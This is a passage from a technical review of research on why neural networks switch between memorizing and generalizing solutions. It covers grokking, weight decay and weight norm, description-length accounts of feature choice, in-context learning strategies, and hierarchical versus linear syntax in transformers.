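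3. The test accuracy after such a reversion will not depend on the strength of weight decay.
4. Near D_crit, a network may end up with a mixture of both circuits and only middling test accuracy. They call this semi-grokking.

They tested the predictions on one-layer transformers that added modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible pairs. Testing the first prediction required networks that each had only one kind of circuit. They got memorizing networks by training on random labels, which no rule fits. For generalizing networks, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the output scores. The norm needed for a given score rose with dataset size in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones.

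Efficiency varied a lot across seeds, though, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Random labels may also make memorizing look less efficient than it is. Real sums satisfy a + b = b + a, so a network can store one answer for two pairs, which it can't do with random labels.

To test the second and third predictions, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on a subset. Final test accuracy went from high to nearly zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Networks also reverted on many of nine other tasks, and for most of these the transition point didn't depend on weight decay.

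Reversion is the best evidence for the efficiency account. The researchers only removed training examples, and the networks already got every remaining pair right. Without the efficiency account, there would be little reason to expect a network to lose a rule that still worked.

### Six runs in 200

Varma and colleagues looked for partial generalization by training ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of D_crit. At least six of the 200 runs ended with clear partial generalization, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One run with 1,532 pairs stayed near 55% for ten million epochs, then rose to 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. They guess that many of the partial cases would have generalized fully with more training, so even these six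 may not be stable mixtures.

Their theory allowed for partial generalization but did not require it. In their model, multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ. They proved that under ordinary weight decay, the best network uses both circuits if κ is less than 2, and only the more efficient one if κ is 2 or more. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, at which a circuit that needs twice the norm for the same output gets an eighth of the other's strength. But a two-layer ReLU network has κ = 2, and a transformer's output grows even faster with its weights. The model therefore suggests that transformers should not end up with a mixture, and the six runs add little support for it.

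D_crit also depended on where training started. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, while networks that had already generalized fell to about 70% only with 800 to 1,000. These sizes should match if the efficiencies of the two circuits alone determined D_crit. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. In a related comparison, networks that started from the generalizing solution always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch doesn't always reach the most efficient solution.

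### Holding the norm fixed

Weight norm usually falls as a network groks, but this correlation doesn't show that the fall causes generalization. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as unclear. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship by controlling the norm directly.

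They first trained two-layer networks normally on a 59-position clock. The networks generalized when their norm had fallen to about 55, whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the pairs. The researchers then trained networks on 40% of the pairs. Once the networks had memorized those pairs, the researchers rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value.

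| Held norm (multiple of the usual value) | Median steps until the network generalized |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

So the networks could generalize without reaching any particular norm. A higher norm only delayed generalization, and up to a multiple of 1.25, each increase of 0.1 roughly doubled the time it took. At 1.30, no network generalized within 20,000 steps, and an earlier report by the same group had mistakenly concluded that the higher norm prevented generalization. Sager and colleagues measured the norm of the part of the weights that has no immediate effect on the training outputs, and they also found that no single early value separated the runs that later generalized from those that didn't.

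The repeated rescaling did not itself cause the delay, because holding the norm at its usual value caused none. Rescaling the weights once and then training without holding the norm fixed had little effect.

These results are compatible with circuit efficiency, because a network with a fixed total norm can still widen its gaps by shifting weight from memorized answers to the Fourier algorithm. They count against the simpler idea that a network generalizes because its norm falls below a threshold. But Truong and colleagues did not change the relative efficiency of the two circuits, so their experiment better explains when a network generalizes than why it learns the generalizing algorithm.

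The effect also depends on the architecture and the task. Many transformers use layer normalization, which rescales the activity inside the network. In such a transformer, holding any one group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. Without layer normalization, the delay rose about twice as steeply as in the two-layer network. On sparse parity, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of using less weight decay.

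### Generalizing while the training loss is flat

In Varma and colleagues' account, a network replaces its memorizing circuit because doing so lowers the total loss. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, show that the cross-entropy doesn't have to fall at the same time.

They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 80% of the sums on a 31-position clock. They used weight decay and a training method whose steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss is flat. Besides accuracy, they measured the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on the sum a + b. At each stage, they also fitted a separate output layer to the training pairs, without adding it to the network, to test whether the hidden layer already contained enough information to compute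 the sums of new pairs.

Before starting the final 20 runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000. In every run, the network got all the training pairs right throughout this window, and its cross-entropy stayed near 1.5 and varied by less than 8%. Accuracy on the held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 2% to 12%. The separate output layer reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500, but the network's own output layer did not reach it until update 9,631 or later.

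The cross-entropy leaves out the weight penalty, so the total loss could still have fallen as weight decay shrank the hidden weights, which started out large. A network that keeps the same cross-entropy with smaller weights has become more efficient. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tracked features and cross-entropy, not the efficiency of competing circuits, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the efficiency explanation.

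One of the two proofs describes a competition between parts of a network. The network starts from specially constructed weights, with a fixed group of neurons that gets every training pair right from the beginning. Other neurons override this group on the held-out pairs until weight decay shrinks those other neurons, and accuracy on the held-out pairs then goes from zero to 100%.

However, a flat loss is not typical of grokking. With three to five hidden layers, 117 of 120 runs met a similar criterion, but none did when the researchers changed the size of the clock, the width or the type of update without retuning. In a one-block transformer, the cross-entropy even rose as the network generalized, but only when an adjustable multiplier on the output scores slowly shrank.

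### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it. Still, weight decay helps in many experiments. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), transformers learning modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to generalize with a weight decay of 1.0 and 98,000 with 0.1, and never generalized without it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that on a ten-position clock, 20% of runs generalized with no weight decay and 90% with a decay of 0.1. No runs generalized with 1.0, because the decay was too strong for the network to learn.

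Some of these failures may have a purely numerical cause. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that without regularization, training can push the scores so high that rounding errors stop the network from learning. When they changed the function that turns scores into probabilities, networks grokked without regularization. Weight decay may therefore help partly by keeping the scores low enough to avoid these errors, an effect unrelated to circuit efficiency.

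Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained networks to imitate a network that had already generalized on a clock of a different size. The new networks generalized from only 20% of the pairs, with no weight decay and a rising norm, while networks trained from scratch on the same pairs failed. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential. But the first network's output probabilities carry information that the correct answers alone do not, so the imitating networks don't face the same choice between two algorithms as networks trained only on the answers. The estimate of the critical size, 25% of the pairs, also depends on training for at most 30,000 iterations. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 pairs, 12% of the total, and it generalized after about 18 million epochs.

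Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent probably has another bias that has a similar effect to weight decay and adds to it. This would explain why grokking is slower with less weight decay but doesn't always disappear without it. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) gives the idea some theoretical support by discussing how a tendency toward large margins could favor generalization late in training. But that tendency can't explain grokking in Gromov's networks, which used squared error, because squared error penalizes scores that overshoot their targets. Unless someone specifies how strong the extra bias is and when it applies, the reply is consistent with almost any result from training without weight decay.

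Networks may not need weight decay to keep a rule they have learned. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing weight decay from a transformer that had learned a parentheses task reduced its accuracy by only 0.009. That fits the efficiency account, in which a network reverts only if it has both weight decay and too little data. However, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network without weight decay that generalized, then stopped generalizing much later as its norm kept rising.

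### Learned features as a rival cause

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) explain grokking differently in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. A network in the lazy regime behaves as if its kernel were fixed, so it fits the training data using the features it started with. In the rich regime, it learns new features. If the initial features suit the task badly, the network can fit the training data in the lazy regime and generalize only after its features change.

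A two-layer network trained on 90% of the sums modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with squared error and no weight decay, grokked while its weight norm rose. Multiplying the network's output by a constant controls its laziness. A larger constant lets small weight changes produce large output changes, which keeps the network lazy for longer. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, a small enough constant removed the delay before generalization. Raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising the constant from 0.5 to 1.4 then brought it back.

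Kumar and colleagues accept that networks memorize first and generalize later, but they reject the claim that the generalizing algorithm's greater efficiency causes the switch. The weight norm rises in their experiments, so grokking doesn't require it to fall. This doesn't show that the generalizing algorithm is less efficient, because efficiency depends on the lowest-norm circuit for each algorithm, not on the network's norm at two moments in one run. Still, without weight decay, it is unclear why a difference in efficiency would make the network switch.

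Reversion is harder for the feature-learning account to explain. It isn't obvious why a network that has learned good features would lose them when it still fits a smaller training set. Kumar and colleagues also say they can't specify how much data grokking requires. So feature learning probably explains much of the delay before generalization, while efficiency better explains which solution a network with weight decay ends up with.

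Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, connect the two explanations. With squared error, weight decay prevents a network from fitting its training data exactly. For a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed kernel, the fraction of a mode that it leaves unfitted is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ),

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ is the mode's eigenvalue. With λ = 0.01, a mode with eigenvalue 1 keeps 2% of its error and a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 keeps 67%. This leftover error continues to change the network's features after it has fitted the training data. The theory predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and Pracher and colleagues confirmed this in a large grid of networks trained on modular addition.

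The same timing can arise without feature learning. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived it for linear models, whose features never change. In these models, weight decay slowly removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect predictions on the training data but causes errors on new data. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes instead that random noise during training eventually frees a network from a poor solution. The timing of grokking is therefore not enough to establish which explanation is right.

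### Only two kinds of algorithm

The argument about dataset size distinguishes algorithms that need larger weights for each new example from those that don't. It can't be used to predict which of two generalizing algorithms a network will learn. Clock and pizza, for instance, both work for every pair of inputs, so neither needs larger weights when training pairs are added.

In principle, one could also rank generalizing circuits by efficiency. Varma and colleagues speculate that the networks in their partially generalizing runs moved through a series of increasingly efficient generalizing circuits, and that some sets of frequencies are more efficient than others, but they did not identify these circuits. Networks may not end up with the most efficient circuit, though. In the earlier experiments on reordering five items, they more often learned the four-row representation with the smaller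 gap at a fixed norm.

The account of memorization is also vague. Varma and colleagues did not know what algorithm their networks used to memorize, so they counted whatever the Fourier algorithm didn't explain as memorization. They also assume that no circuits of intermediate efficiency lie between the memorizing and generalizing ones, which is unlikely in networks that learn many skills at once. Finally, the existence of a critical dataset size doesn't favor weight norm over description length, because a list of answers also gets longer with every example while a rule stays the same length.

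Both rules in the parentheses experiment work on all new strings like those in training, so a larger training set of the same kind wouldn't make either rule less efficient. The same is true of the linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions, even though some networks adopt the hierarchical rule only late in training.

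## Trading fit against description length as data grow

More data can change which of two rules a network learns if one fits the data better. A short but inaccurate rule may be better for a small training set, and a longer, more accurate one for a large training set. The two-part code quantifies this trade-off.

### The two-part code

Imagine a sender who has N inputs and their correct labels, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender first transmits a model that gives each possible label a probability, then uses the model to transmit the labels. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. If the model takes L bits and the labels take r bits each on average, the whole message takes

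L + rN bits.

This is a straight line when plotted against N, starting at L with slope r. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the shortest total message.

Suppose the inputs are colored pictures of handwritten digits, the labels are "low" (0 to 4) and "high" (5 to 9), and the color matches the label 75% of the time. Suppose also that a model using only the color takes 50 bits to describe. It is wrong a quarter of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.811 bits. A model that reads the digit's shape takes 5,000 bits to describe but is always right, so encoding the labels takes no additional bits.

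| Examples | Color model (bits) | Shape model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 861 | 5,000 |
| 6,100 | 4,999 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 16,276 | 5,000 |

The lines cross at (5,000 − 50)/0.811, or about 6,100 examples. The color model gives the shorter message below that size and the shape model above it.

On an ambiguous training set, the candidates fit equally well, so their lines are parallel and never cross. The two-part code then favors the shorter candidate at every dataset size. As with any description length, which candidate is shorter can depend on the choice of language. The same is true of two grammars that both account for every sentence.

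### Networks that never switched

In 2020, Shah and colleagues trained networks that relied only on the simplest feature, even though it allowed only 95% accuracy. That feature left the class of 10% of the examples undecided, while the two classes alternated in seven bands along each of the other features. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and weight decay didn't help. But the same networks learned the seven-band features perfectly from the same number of examples once the researchers removed the simplest feature.

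A two-part code that described the features as ordinary programs would not have made that choice. Each example the blurred feature leaves undecided takes one bit, which averages 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits for the 40,000 examples that Shah and colleagues report for their seven-band data. A seven-band rule needs six cutting points instead of one, which adds only about 50 bits at ten bits per cutting point, so it gives the shorter total code beyond about 500 examples. Either the networks were not minimizing anything like a two-part code, or a seven-band feature adds far more than 50 bits to the description of a network.

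### Colored digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues allowed for the second possibility by using networks to measure the description length of each feature. Like Shah and colleagues, they used partly artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues attribute the use of such data to the lack of a general definition of a feature, which makes features hard to separate in natural images.

The task was to label digits as low or high, as in the example above. Each picture belonged to one of two environments. In the first, low digits were green and high digits were red; in the second, the colors were reversed. Color alone therefore predicted the label only to the extent that one environment was more common than the other. Some experiments added a watermark at the edge of the picture, a column of 32 pixels drawn from K patterns for that environment. A network that had memorized all 2K patterns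 could identify the environment from the watermark and then use the color to determine the label.

This produced two contests. In the first, without informative watermarks, color was easy to learn but only 75% accurate, while shape was harder to learn but always right. In the second, the environments were equally common, so color alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, which limited shape to 85% accuracy, and then assigned the colors to match the flipped labels. The watermark and color together predicted every label, but a network had to memorize 100 patterns to use them. The theory predicts that networks in the second contest will rely on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and on watermarks at large ones. More data should then make them worse on pictures from a new environment.

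To estimate a model's description length, Marty and colleagues used prequential coding. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. After each label arrives, both train the network on all the labels so far and use it to encode the next one. At the end, the receiver has the same trained network as the sender, although the sender never transmitted any weights. The early labels took more bits than the final network would have needed for them, and this excess is the estimate:

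L ≈ Σ_i [−log₂ p_i(y_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i)],

where p_i(y_i) is the probability that the network gave label i after training on the earlier ones, and p_N(y_i) is the probability from the final network. If a network guesses at random for the first 300 labels and gets every later one right, the estimate is 300 bits. Retraining after every label would take too long, so the researchers retrained at a series of increasing dataset sizes.

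They made this estimate for each feature separately, using training sets in which they had shuffled everything else. They predicted that networks would switch from one feature to another at the dataset sizes where the resulting lines crossed. They then trained networks on the intact pictures and shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures. They measured the actual switching point as the dataset size at which shuffling the second feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

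Marty and colleagues repeated this while varying the amount of label noise, the balance between the environments and the number of watermark patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee. In the second contest, the networks' reliance on shape peaked and then fell as the training set grew, as predicted. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it considers only models that use one feature at a time.

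### Simple or quickly learned

In this theory, a feature counts as simple if the same kind of network learns it from few examples. The claim that networks prefer simple features when data are scarce is therefore almost true by definition. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that in their approach "simplicity relates to ease of learning".

The theory can even do without description lengths. Let ℓ(n) be the test loss, in bits per label, of a network trained on n examples with only one informative feature. Marty and colleagues also allow partly trained models as candidates. If a model that stops at n examples does equally well on the intact pictures, its total message for N labels is

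∫₀ⁿ [ℓ(m) − ℓ(n)] dm + Nℓ(n).

As long as ℓ keeps falling, this is smallest at n = N, where it equals the area under the learning curve from 0 to N. So the theory predicts that a network will use whichever feature, when learned alone, has the smaller total loss up to dataset size N.

This is still a real prediction, because the learning curves come from separate training sets and the researchers fitted no parameter to what happened when the features competed. The networks could instead have kept the first feature they learned, or used several features from the start. One could apply the same calculation to the data with seven bands. If the theory is right, those networks should stop using the blurred feature at some larger dataset size, which one could predict from their learning curves.

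The prediction may not need the idea of compression. Under a rival rule that doesn't involve simplicity, a network uses whichever feature gives the lower loss at its current dataset size, without adding up the losses at smaller sizes. Suppose color gives a loss of 0.811 bits per label at every dataset size, while shape gives a loss of 1 bit until the network has 1,000 examples and zero after that. The rival rule predicts a switch from color to shape at 1,000 examples, and the area rule predicts one at 1,233. The two rules are so similar that a high correlation across many settings might not show which is right.

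### Two ways to learn from context

In-context learning allows a different test, because researchers can write down the competing predictors exactly and estimate their description lengths without training a network. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied transformers on three kinds of task: linear regression, classification, and predicting the color of the next ball drawn from an urn. N is the number of training steps, each with fresh sequences, and the task diversity D is the number of different urns or regression problems used in training.

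The **memorizing predictor** assumes that a sequence comes from one of the D training tasks. It weights each task by how well that task explains the sequence so far, then averages their predictions. The **generalizing predictor** assumes that the task could be any from the wider distribution that produced the training tasks.

Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the first two balls drawn are red. The probability of drawing two reds is 81% from the first urn and 4% from the second, so the memorizing predictor puts 95% of its weight on the first urn and assigns a probability of 87% to red on the next draw. The generalizing predictor gives equal prior weight to every proportion of red, so it assigns red a probability of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 75%.

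The difference is greater with a new urn. If half its balls are red, the generalizing predictor's estimate approaches 50% over a long sequence. The memorizing predictor's estimate approaches 20%, because the training urn with 20% red balls is the one that better fits an even mixture.

With few training tasks, the transformers quickly came to behave like the memorizing predictor. With many, they behaved like the generalizing one until training ended. With an intermediate number, they generalized first and later reverted to memorizing, which is the opposite order to grokking. The memorizing predictor's lower loss on the training tasks explains the reversion, but it is harder to explain why the networks generalized first.

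### The log-odds

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian choice between the memorizing predictor M and the generalizing predictor G. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of M against G are

η = ln[P(data given M)/P(data given G)] + ln[P(M)/P(G)].

The first term measures fit. For an ideal learner that has seen N sequences, this term would be NΔL, where ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M. But networks learn less from later sequences than from earlier ones. The gap between their loss and its final value typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N^α, and the sum of such terms over N steps grows as N^(1−α), so Wurgaft and colleagues replace N with γN^(1−α). At α = 0.5, training 100 times as long provides only 10 times as much evidence.

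The second term measures simplicity. The coding theorem suggests a prior probability of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the predictor's shortest program. Wurgaft and colleagues use 2^(−K^β) to allow for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. Together, these steps give

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β,

where ΔK(D)^β is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β). The predicted output is an average of the two predictors, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on M. With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, the log-odds are zero exactly where the lines of the two-part code cross.

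The derivation has a gap. Wurgaft and colleagues define γ by dividing by the predictor's own loss, which differs between M and G. Taken literally, this definition would make the losses cancel and leave no fit term. They treat γ as a single constant, so the formula is better seen as a reasonable assumption than as a derived result.

To estimate K, they wrote each predictor as a short Python program and bundled it with any tables it needed, such as the proportions in every training urn. They compressed each bundle with four standard compressors and took the smallest result. Only the memorizing predictor needs a table that grows with every added task.

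### Three fitted numbers

For each version of a task, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 networks with different values of D. They fitted α, β and γ to 80% of the combinations of N and D and kept the other 20% for testing. An earlier method fitted a separate mixing weight for every combination, which would take more than 900 weights on many of the same grids of N and D.

The formula closely matched the transformers' outputs, including on combinations left out of the fit. Across 72 grids of these combinations, it explained 97% of the variation in the regression outputs on average, had an agreement score of 0.92 with the classification outputs, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the urn outputs. The predicted weight on M also had a correlation of 0.98 or more with the networks' measured position between the two predictors, a quantity the researchers had not fitted directly. But the held-out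 combinations came from the same grids and probably had close neighbors among the fitted ones, so they mainly test whether the formula interpolates well.

A more demanding prediction concerns the time of reversion. Setting η to zero gives

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

As D grows, the memorizing predictor gets longer, and its loss advantage shrinks because a large collection of tasks resembles the whole distribution. The exponent outside the brackets is greater than 1, so it magnifies both effects. For example, if the numerator grows as D^0.5, the loss advantage falls as 1/D^0.5, and α is 0.5, then doubling the number of tasks quadruples the time to reversion.

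In the urn task, the time did grow faster than linearly with D. Wurgaft and colleagues trained one network for ten million steps to follow the trend to 512 urns. In the last two reversions they observed, however, the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than predicted. The researchers had chosen a gradually falling learning rate here because it brought the networks' behavior closer to the theory's predictions. With a constant rate, some networks leveled off before fully reverting, and small changes to the falling schedule could undo the improvement.

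### An adjustable penalty

The exponent β strongly affects the penalty on complexity. If one predictor takes 1,000 bits and the other 2,000, the original prior makes the longer one 2^1000 times less likely. With β = 0.5, the factor is only about 2^13. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed β from the formula, the penalty became far too severe, so the original prior's definite prediction was wrong.

The fitted β also fell exponentially as they widened the networks, and the wider networks memorized more. They suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. That may be true, but they fitted β at each width after training, so the result describes the effect of width without predicting it. One could use the exponential curve to choose β for a new width before training a network of that width.

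An adjustable β makes it hard to tell what the measure of simplicity contributes. The memorizing predictor's compressed size grows roughly in proportion to D. Almost any other measure that grows with the number of stored tasks, such as the number of table entries or the squared weight norm needed to hold them, would give a similar curve. If the other measure grew as a different power of D, a different β could compensate.

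The same order of learning can also arise without a preference for short programs, because estimating more parameters takes more data. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyzes a model in which documents come from D topics. The in-context solution has K² parameters regardless of the number of topics, where K is now the number of different words. The specialized solution has to estimate about DK. With 100 words and 1,000 topics, that is 10,000 parameters against 100,000. Above some number of topics, the in-context solution therefore emerges first, and adding topics lengthens the period before the specialized solution replaces it.

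The simplicity measure failed in three classification conditions, where the transformers strongly favored memorizing when there were few items, even though the two programs compressed to about the same size. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the generalizing program's size by five in those conditions only, and the fit became good. They report the change and call it a heuristic, but it adjusts the measure to an outcome they already knew.

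They also considered only two predictors. Very early in training, transformers resemble neither, and in regression they may give the same average answer every time. Under the formula, an untrained network would generalize perfectly, so the researchers excluded this period using a cutoff based on how well any mixture of the two predictors fitted. Other tasks have more candidate predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares four, two that memorize and two that generalize. The losses of one memorizing and one generalizing predictor cross as the number of training tasks grows, so a network could change strategy at that point even without a penalty on complexity.

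### Complexity from the loss surface

Another way to measure complexity is to examine how the loss changes near the trained network's weights. Some changes to the weights raise the loss sharply and others hardly at all. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the volume of nearby settings with at most ε extra loss shrinks as ε decreases. This volume is proportional to ε^λ, apart from a slowly varying factor.

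Suppose a network has a single weight w. If the extra loss is w², the settings with extra loss of at most ε form an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, the loss is flatter near its minimum, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore similar to a count of the weights in use, except that weights needing little precision count for less.

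Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect this measure to the two-part code. They prove that when the network can model the data exactly, some two-part code exceeds the length of an ideal code by λ log n for n examples, plus smaller terms. This code gives short descriptions to models that occupy a large volume of weight settings, and the network's architecture takes the place of the programming language. In language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, they also found that models with larger estimated coefficients were generally harder to compress without raising the loss.

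Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, apply the coefficient to the reversion from generalizing to memorizing. In Bayesian learning, each solution has a score of approximately

nℓ + λ ln n,

where ℓ is its loss, and the lower score wins. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower than the generalizing one but a coefficient 50 higher. At 1,000 examples it gains 10 on loss and gives up 345 on complexity. It has the lower score only after about 54,500 examples.

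The researchers trained some two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and others on an unlimited supply. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more ended near the generalizing one. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks approached the generalizing predictor before moving to the memorizing one. They were trained without weight decay, so an explicit penalty on weight norm can't explain why they generalized first.

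Performance on new tasks peaked at step 2,570 with 16 tasks and at step 14,700 with 128, so eight times as many tasks took less than six times as long. This slower-than-linear growth doesn't contradict Wurgaft and colleagues, because the peak marks the beginning of the reversion rather than its midpoint, but it shows that the trend depends on how one defines the time of reversion.

The measured coefficients partly supported the explanation. Among networks that ended up memorizing, the coefficient rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of the generalizing solution at about the diversity where reversion began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have memorized the tasks only approximately. Measuring the network can reveal this, whereas the compressed table that Wurgaft and colleagues used cannot, because it has to grow with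 every task. But the network is measured after training, so Carroll and colleagues could make only qualitative predictions. They also could not measure the memorizing solution at high diversity, because no network reached it.

They also leave open why networks with 362 or more tasks never reverted. By the Bayesian formula, they should all revert eventually, because nℓ grows faster than λ ln n. The memorizing solution may not fit in the network, training may have been too short, or the networks may have become less able to change. Wurgaft and colleagues favor the explanation that training was too short, since their own high-diversity networks were still moving slowly toward memorizing when it ended. If the time to reversion rises steeply enough with the number of tasks, no practical experiment can distinguish a network that will revert from one that never will.

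Grokking is harder to fit into this account. In both formulas, complexity matters less as training goes on, so a network should move from simple solutions to complex ones. But a network that groks goes the other way, from a long list of answers to a short rule. Carroll and colleagues note that their main formula doesn't cover such changes, and that a Bayesian explanation would have to rely on the smaller terms that the formula leaves out.

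## Hierarchical or linear syntax: what trained networks choose

The linear and hierarchical rules for forming questions both fit the training data, and more data of the same kind would not rule either out, so which rule a network learns should reveal its inductive bias. But researchers got opposite results and took several years to work out why.

### The two tasks

In question formation, both rules turn "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" They differ on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" because the first auxiliary, "doesn't", is in the relative clause. The linear rule moves that auxiliary to the front, producing "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, "does", producing "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

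Tense inflection turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. Under the hierarchical rule the verb agrees with its subject, and under the linear rule it agrees with the most recent noun. In "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", both rules change the verb to "smiles" because both nouns are singular. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", the hierarchical rule still gives "smiles", but the linear rule gives "smile".

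Most later work uses the question formation data from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020). McCoy and colleagues generated the sentences from a small artificial grammar with 75 words. In half of the 100,000 training examples, the network has to turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it has to copy a statement unchanged. Some of the copied statements have a relative clause on the subject, but none of the statements that become questions do. In the out-of-distribution test, the network has to form questions from statements that have a relative clause on the subject.

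Researchers usually score only the first word of a test question, because networks often garble the rest. McCoy and colleagues left out sentences whose two auxiliaries are the same, so the first word shows which auxiliary the network moved. A network that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%. Guessing among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" would score about 25%, so 0% is far below chance. Scores between 0% and 100% are harder to interpret, because the network may be mixing the rules or following neither.

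Even a score of 100% doesn't prove that a network works out the phrase structure. The rule "move the first auxiliary that doesn't directly follow 'who' or 'that'" also gives the right question for the sentence about the walrus that doesn't sing, but it fails on "My walrus who the dogs don't see does move". Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested these two kinds of relative clause separately. Their networks favored the right auxiliary on both, so this shortcut can't explain the high scores.

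### Early results: mostly linear

Linguists care about question formation because of Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they all learn the hierarchical one, so Chomsky concluded that they must have an innate preference for it. McCoy and colleagues wanted to know which features of a neural network could give it such a preference.

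They trained recurrent networks with every pairing of three types of memory unit and three ways of looking back at the input, using 100 seeds for each. The median scores on the first word were as follows:

| Memory unit | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | failed the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

These design choices have no obvious connection to grammar, and their effects don't combine in a simple way. Simple networks scored higher with attention by content than with attention by position, but GRUs scored lower. McCoy and colleagues found one likely cause of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. A GRU keeps the values in its memory between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM's can grow without limit, which makes it easier to count word positions. When they bounded the LSTM's values, its median score with attention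 by position rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%.

Scores also varied with the random seed, from 17% to 90% for simple networks with attention by content. The only networks that preferred the hierarchical rule on both tasks were given the correct syntax tree of each sentence and processed the words along its branches.

Transformers appeared to generalize even more linearly. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) reported a median first-word score of 0.03% on question formation, with almost no variation across ten seeds. The transformers also tended to follow the linear rule on tense inflection, on placing "not" in a sentence, and on identifying whom "himself" refers to.

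### Longer training

Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training when accuracy stops improving on held-out sentences like those in the training set. Both rules get all of these sentences right, so accuracy on them can't show whether a network is still moving from one rule to the other.

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five depths from two to ten layers. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from below 40% when early stopping would have ended training to about 90% at the end. On tense inflection, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. They call this structural grokking, although the network starts from a rule rather than memorized answers.

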